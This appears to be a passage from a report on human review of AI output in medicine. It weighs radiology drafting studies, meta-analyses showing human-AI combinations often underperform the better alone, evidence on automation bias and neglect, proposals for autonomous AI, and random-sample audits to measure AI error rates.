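Studies of drafted radiology reports are more encouraging. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), three readers reported on 20 chest CT scans, sometimes from an AI draft and sometimes from a standard template. The researchers planted one to three errors in the drafts for half of the scans. The median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 seconds with the drafts. An experienced radiologist found about 8 clinically significant errors in 30 reports based on drafts and about 11 in 29 reports based on the template.

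About 15 of those 30 drafts contained planted errors, so the readers must have corrected many of these errors, unless the errors were too minor to count. But the figures don't separate planted errors that readers accepted from findings that the draft omitted and the readers also missed. With only three readers, the study could also have failed to detect a sizeable difference in accuracy. Four of the researchers worked part-time for a radiology AI company.

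The template already described a normal scan, with statements such as "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs), and the reader changed whatever was wrong. If she overlooked some fluid, the template's false statement stayed in her report. Readers working without AI therefore also started from a ready-made answer, so the experiment compared two kinds of draft.

Huang and colleagues, who measured the 29-second saving on X-rays, studied routine care. They compared 11,980 reports that started from AI drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written earlier. The radiologists edited the drafts rather than simply approving them, typically making 31 word changes per 100 AI-written words for chest X-rays and 63 for other X-rays.

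Other radiologists rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had started from a draft. They found no significant difference in overall accuracy, unnecessary content or omissions. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the reports with AI and 16 of those without. The researchers did not assign the drafts at random, but radiologists without access to the AI did not become faster over the same period, so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain the time saved.

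Drafts may help less experienced readers more. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists reported on each patient's X-ray, one by editing an AI draft and the other by writing a report. The edited reports averaged 4.36 for quality and the others 4.12. A senior radiologist then revised both before the hospital used them.

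None of these radiology studies had readers record their findings before opening the draft. Radiologists could do this with less effort than most reviewers, because a few words such as "fluid on the left, no nodule" would capture the main findings. Huang and colleagues' rating method could also miss some omissions, because the raters judged finished reports, and the death-certificate studies suggest that people who can see an existing answer find fewer of its errors.

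## Whether human judgement still adds accuracy when the AI is better

Human-first review protects the reviewer's judgement from the AI's influence. That improves the final decision only if her judgement adds something the AI's output lacks and she can tell when to prefer it. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, a reviewer who approved everything unread scored higher than one who thought for herself. Pooled results from hundreds of experiments suggest that many real reviewers would also score higher by accepting the AI's output every time.

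### What the pooled studies found

Two older reviews dealt mainly with the harm that automated advice can do. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed 74 studies from health care and other fields. It reported that clinicians gave up a right answer for a system's wrong one in 6 to 11 percent of consultations, close to the 7 percent that Rosbach and colleagues later found among pathologists. We can't tell from that range whether the systems did more harm than good, because it leaves out the consultations in which advice corrected a mistake.

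Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, only six of them in health care. They found automation bias even in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to check, although many researchers had believed it arises only when people juggle several tasks. Reducing a reviewer's distractions may therefore not be enough to prevent the bias.

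Neither review tested whether a person and an AI together beat the better of the two. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the combination. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, it converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. A positive *g* means the combination did better.

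In October 2026 the same team published a second meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first. It pools 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 of those results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

| Combination of person and AI | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
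| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval for the second comparison | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The second comparison is demanding because researchers use the scores themselves to decide which was better. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will still score higher by chance, and the combination is then compared with that lucky score. Chance matters less when the AI is much better than the person.

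In the 2024 analysis, when people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54), though still better than people alone. Combinations lost accuracy on decisions (*g* = −0.27) and showed a gain on tasks that involved creating something (*g* = 0.19), though that gain could be chance. Showing an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

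Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with one study in which the screen, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same across tasks.

| Share right | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

For every 100 hotel reviews, people must have changed at least four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For every 100 birds, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Participants saw the AI's prediction together with the item, so the bird result also shows that AI-first review can be more accurate than either the person or the AI alone.

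Neither meta-analysis reports separate results for AI-first and human-first review. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, but that person may or may not have made an initial judgement before seeing it. The results therefore don't show that AI-first review caused the pooled loss or that human-first review would remove it.

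Both analyses found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, but this evidence is thin. The 2024 analysis had only three such experiments, and the gain could have been due to chance. The 2026 association was statistically significant, but Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways. The size of the 2026 loss is also uncertain. Leaving out eight unusual experiments of the 54 shrinks it from −0.35 to −0.20.

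### Radiologists who moved towards the AI and gained nothing

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (working paper, 2023; latest revision August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied why combinations of humans and AI fall short. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays and estimate the probability of each possible abnormality. Sometimes the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers scored these estimates against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

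The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, they moved their own about 18 percent closer to them, but their average error barely changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error was 0.226 without the AI and 0.003 higher with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced the error by 4 percent.

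The AI's lead over the radiologists depends on who defines the right answer. When the researchers used the average opinion of the other participants who had seen the clinical history as the standard, instead of the five specialists, the AI beat only 43 percent of the radiologists. By that standard, seeing the AI's output did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average either.

To explain the missing gain, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources:

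final odds = (strength of the AI's evidence)^*b* × (radiologist's own odds)^*d*.

A radiologist who combined the AI's evidence with her own perfectly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and would count as the AI's evidence only what the AI adds to her own reading. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much too little weight. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

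Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make a radiologist's judgements worse on average, because she still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. But the radiologists also made the double-counting error described earlier, treating the AI's output as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray. That error makes a radiologist too sure, and it can also move her judgement in the wrong direction.

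Suppose 15 percent of all patients have a disease. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow on 200 films and estimates a 50 percent chance of disease for each. Half of those patients have the disease, so her estimate is right on average. The AI detects more detail in the same shadows. It gives 120 of the films a probability of 70 percent and the other 80 a probability of 20 percent. Both figures are accurate, since 84 of the 120 patients and 16 of the 80 have the disease.

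Now she looks at one of the 80. The AI's output is 20 percent, and since the AI has already taken the shadow into account, she should lower her estimate from 50 to 20 percent. Instead she treats the output as separate evidence, and because 20 percent is higher than the 15 percent for patients in general, she takes it as a sign of disease. In odds, it is 0.25 compared with 0.176, or about 1.4 times as high, so she multiplies her own even odds by 1.4 and arrives at 59 percent. If she also gives the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26, she arrives at 52 percent, which is a smaller error but still an increase.

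The real radiologists behaved similarly. When the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 percent, those who saw it gave higher estimates on average than those who did not, although with perfect reasoning they would have given lower ones. AI assistance reduced the error when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and increased it when the AI was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that AI assistance reduced the average error by 0.095 in a quarter of the assessments and raised it by 0.03 to 0.04 in the rest, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled.

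Human-first review doesn't obviously correct this mistake. A radiologist who has written down "50 percent" has a clear record of her own view, but she still has to work out how much of the AI's output repeats it.

The experiment allows a rough test of whether judging first matters. One group of 159 radiologists saw the AI's probabilities from the start on some patients and never read the same patient twice. Another group of 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then read the same patients again with it. The AI's effect on average error differed between the groups by no more than 0.001, with an uncertainty of about 0.016 either way. Reading without the AI first therefore brought no detectable advantage, and the uncertainty is small enough to rule out an advantage of more than about 7 percent of the average error.

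This is weaker evidence than a trial of human-first review would be. The paper does not describe random assignment of radiologists to the two groups. The second group read its cases in blocks, so a radiologist might have read dozens of other films before seeing the AI's opinion on the first one. Average error doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes each group caught.

### Giving each case to a person or to the AI

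If people are bad at combining their own judgement with the AI's output, an organisation could stop asking them to do so. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should read each film for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, given the AI's probability and a cost of $10 for a radiologist's time. If a missed case costs society less than $100, the AI should decide almost every film. If it costs far more, a radiologist should take part in about 51 percent of films, in most cases without seeing the AI's output. The AI should decide alone when its prediction is confident, because the radiologist does better only when the prediction is uncertain.

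Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the paper, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued more broadly for separating the roles of radiologists and AI in a 2025 editorial. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar said in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). The editorial proposes three arrangements. In the first, the AI prepares the case, for instance by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist interprets the image. In the second, the radiologist interprets the image first and the AI drafts the report. The third assigns whole cases to either the AI or a radiologist, so the AI might clear normal scans and pass abnormal ones to a radiologist.

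Rajpurkar and Topol call the first two arrangements "AI-first" and "doctor-first", but neither is an order of review as this report uses the term, because the person and the AI do different jobs. Nobody has to weigh two opinions on the same question, which avoids both anchoring and the double counting in the example above.

The drawback of allocation is that no radiologist sees the cases where the AI is confident and wrong. A clinic has to decide in advance which of the AI's confident answers to trust, and a change in patients or equipment could make that decision out of date. Allocation may also change how radiologists work. Agarwal and colleagues caution that radiologists may form different expectations about the cases they receive if they know the AI has already removed the easy ones. The paper's calculation does not account for this. Rajpurkar and Topol want pilot programmes to test the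 arrangements in real clinics.

Combining human and AI judgement could still improve accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that someone who combined both sources perfectly would outperform 86 percent of the radiologists, compared with 78 percent for the AI alone. Keeping the two separate gives up some of that gain to avoid the losses from combining them badly. However, the AI in the experiment used only the image, and a radiologist would have less to add to one that also used the clinical history.

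### Letting the AI act without routine review

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues make a more radical proposal in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026). They argue that AI alone is likely to do better than physicians or physician-AI teams at "cognitive" tasks, such as diagnosis and prescribing, and that physicians who stay involved to correct the AI's errors will probably make its performance worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

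They argue that AI already matches or beats physicians at these tasks, and that where AI is consistently better, experiments show that adding a person lowers performance. They also argue that the gap will widen, because AI is improving while physicians who rely on it may lose skill.

For the first step, they cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians scored 15.9 percent on a subset of those cases, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). For the second step, they rely on the 2024 meta-analysis and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which physician-AI teams did no better than the AI alone. They also point to a reluctance to follow algorithms, found in about three-quarters of studies on the topic and strongest among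 experts.

*Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) reports that GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent on a test of diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using it scored 76 percent. But the size of the gap depends on how people and AI work together. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who read the AI's answer first scored only 2 points below the AI's average of 87 percent. A well-designed arrangement may therefore lose little accuracy compared with the AI alone, though the physicians in this trial still didn't outperform it.

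The second step describes past experiments well but is less reliable as a general rule. In nearly all of those experiments, a person could overrule the AI on every case. We can't tell from the results what would happen if a reviewer could step in only where the AI was unsure, or needed a colleague's agreement to overrule it. The 2024 meta-analysis instead concluded from its result that researchers should look for better ways to combine people and AI.

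Accuracy also counts every error equally. Suppose a reviewer wrongly overturns ten correct choices between two equally safe creams, but stops one prescription that would have killed the patient. Her review has added nine errors overall and saved a life. Before an organisation drops review because it lowers accuracy, it should check which errors the reviewers were catching.

Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. They make an exception for radiology, where they think people and AI still work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. But in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI beat most radiologists, and AI assistance did not make them more accurate on average. Two of the four authors on the Emanuel paper have a commercial interest in the outcome. One runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and the other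 has invested in it and in OpenAI.

### Keeping the physician's judgement central

The American Medical Association (AMA) takes the opposite view. In June 2026 it adopted policies under which AI should assist physicians and never make decisions on its own. When the *JAMA* article appeared two months later, AMA chief executive John Whyte replied that physicians have to stay involved because health care is delivered to people. He told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that carrying out a diagnostic test is not in itself practising medicine.

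Whyte's best point is that diagnosis is only one part of care. A patient with chest pain also needs someone to notice that she is frightened, find out what she hasn't mentioned, and take responsibility for what happens next. Tests that supply a complete written case and score the diagnosis don't measure any of this. But this isn't evidence against the narrower claim about accuracy. A physician could remain in charge of care without checking each of the AI's diagnoses, just as physicians now rely on a laboratory's blood results without repeating the test.

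In a survey by the physician network Sermo, 99 percent of physicians said they should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. This preference is not evidence that their final decisions are better, and some of their reasons for it may be legal, since malpractice rules generally hold them responsible for exercising independent judgement.

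Sumant Ranji, a physician, raises a more empirical objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Much of the evidence for AI concerns steps in care, such as choosing tests or following guidelines, and improving a step does not always make patients healthier. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which an AI assistant improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial shows that better scores are a poor substitute for measuring patient outcomes, and the same doubt applies to the scores of physicians who use AI. It doesn't show how AI alone would have done, because it tested AI as an aid to clinicians.

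### Reviewing a sample to measure the AI

Everyone in this dispute needs to know how often the AI is wrong in ordinary use. Routine AI-first review doesn't reveal this, because the errors that reviewers accept aren't recorded as errors. An AI used without review leaves no record of human judgement. Independent review of a random sample can estimate the error rate, even if the reviewers are less accurate than the AI and their answers don't change any decisions. *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (Physicians Practice, 2026) reports that the AMA's policies also call for audits.

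In an invented example, an AI is right on 95 percent of yes-or-no cases, a reviewer is right on 90 percent, and their errors are independent. The reviewer judges 1,000 randomly chosen cases without seeing the AI's answers.

| | Cases out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Both right | 855 |
| AI right, reviewer wrong | 95 |
| AI wrong, reviewer right | 45 |
| Both wrong | 5 |

The AI and the reviewer disagree on 140 cases, or 14 percent, but most of these disagreements are the reviewer's errors. Someone has to settle them without knowing which answer came from the AI. If that person is always right, the estimate of the AI's error rate is 4.5 percent. The true rate is 5 percent, because the reviewer also made five of the AI's errors, and those cases don't show up as disagreements. Real errors tend to coincide, so the estimate would fall further short, as it did for the death-certificate coders. The organisation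 therefore also needs experts to recheck some of the cases on which the AI and the reviewer agreed.

A sample of 1,000 readings would estimate a 5 percent error rate to within a range of about 3.6 to 6.4 percent. The precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total number of cases, so 1,000 readings would be enough for a hospital with 20,000 cases a year or a national programme with 2 million. Independently reviewing every case in the national programme would take 2,000 times as many readings.

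Small samples are much less informative. In the 2026 meta-analysis, for example, AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction. A second AI, from a different company's model family, checked the numbers extracted from 30 papers and found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Even if the second AI missed nothing, the extracted numbers could still contain errors for almost 10 percent of all the papers. The researchers also checked samples of 30 themselves. They say larger independent audits are necessary, and that models from different families may make similar mistakes.

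Measurement gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI in the invented example were right 99 percent of the time, the same reviewer would disagree with it on 108 cases, and the AI would be wrong in only nine of them. Judging the sample would then require a better standard than one reviewer's opinion, such as later test results or a panel of specialists like the five in the X-ray experiment.

The organisation can also use the sample to test whether routine review is worth keeping. After the reviewer has recorded her independent answer, the software can show her the AI's output and let her revise, which makes this part of the exercise human-first review. Suppose her final answers correct 20 of the AI's 50 errors and overturn 30 of its 950 right answers. Reviewing every case this way would lower accuracy from 95% to 94%, and the organisation could see which kinds of error she corrected. Routine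 review would probably do worse than this, since reviewers in an audit, like readers in a study, know that someone will check their answers.
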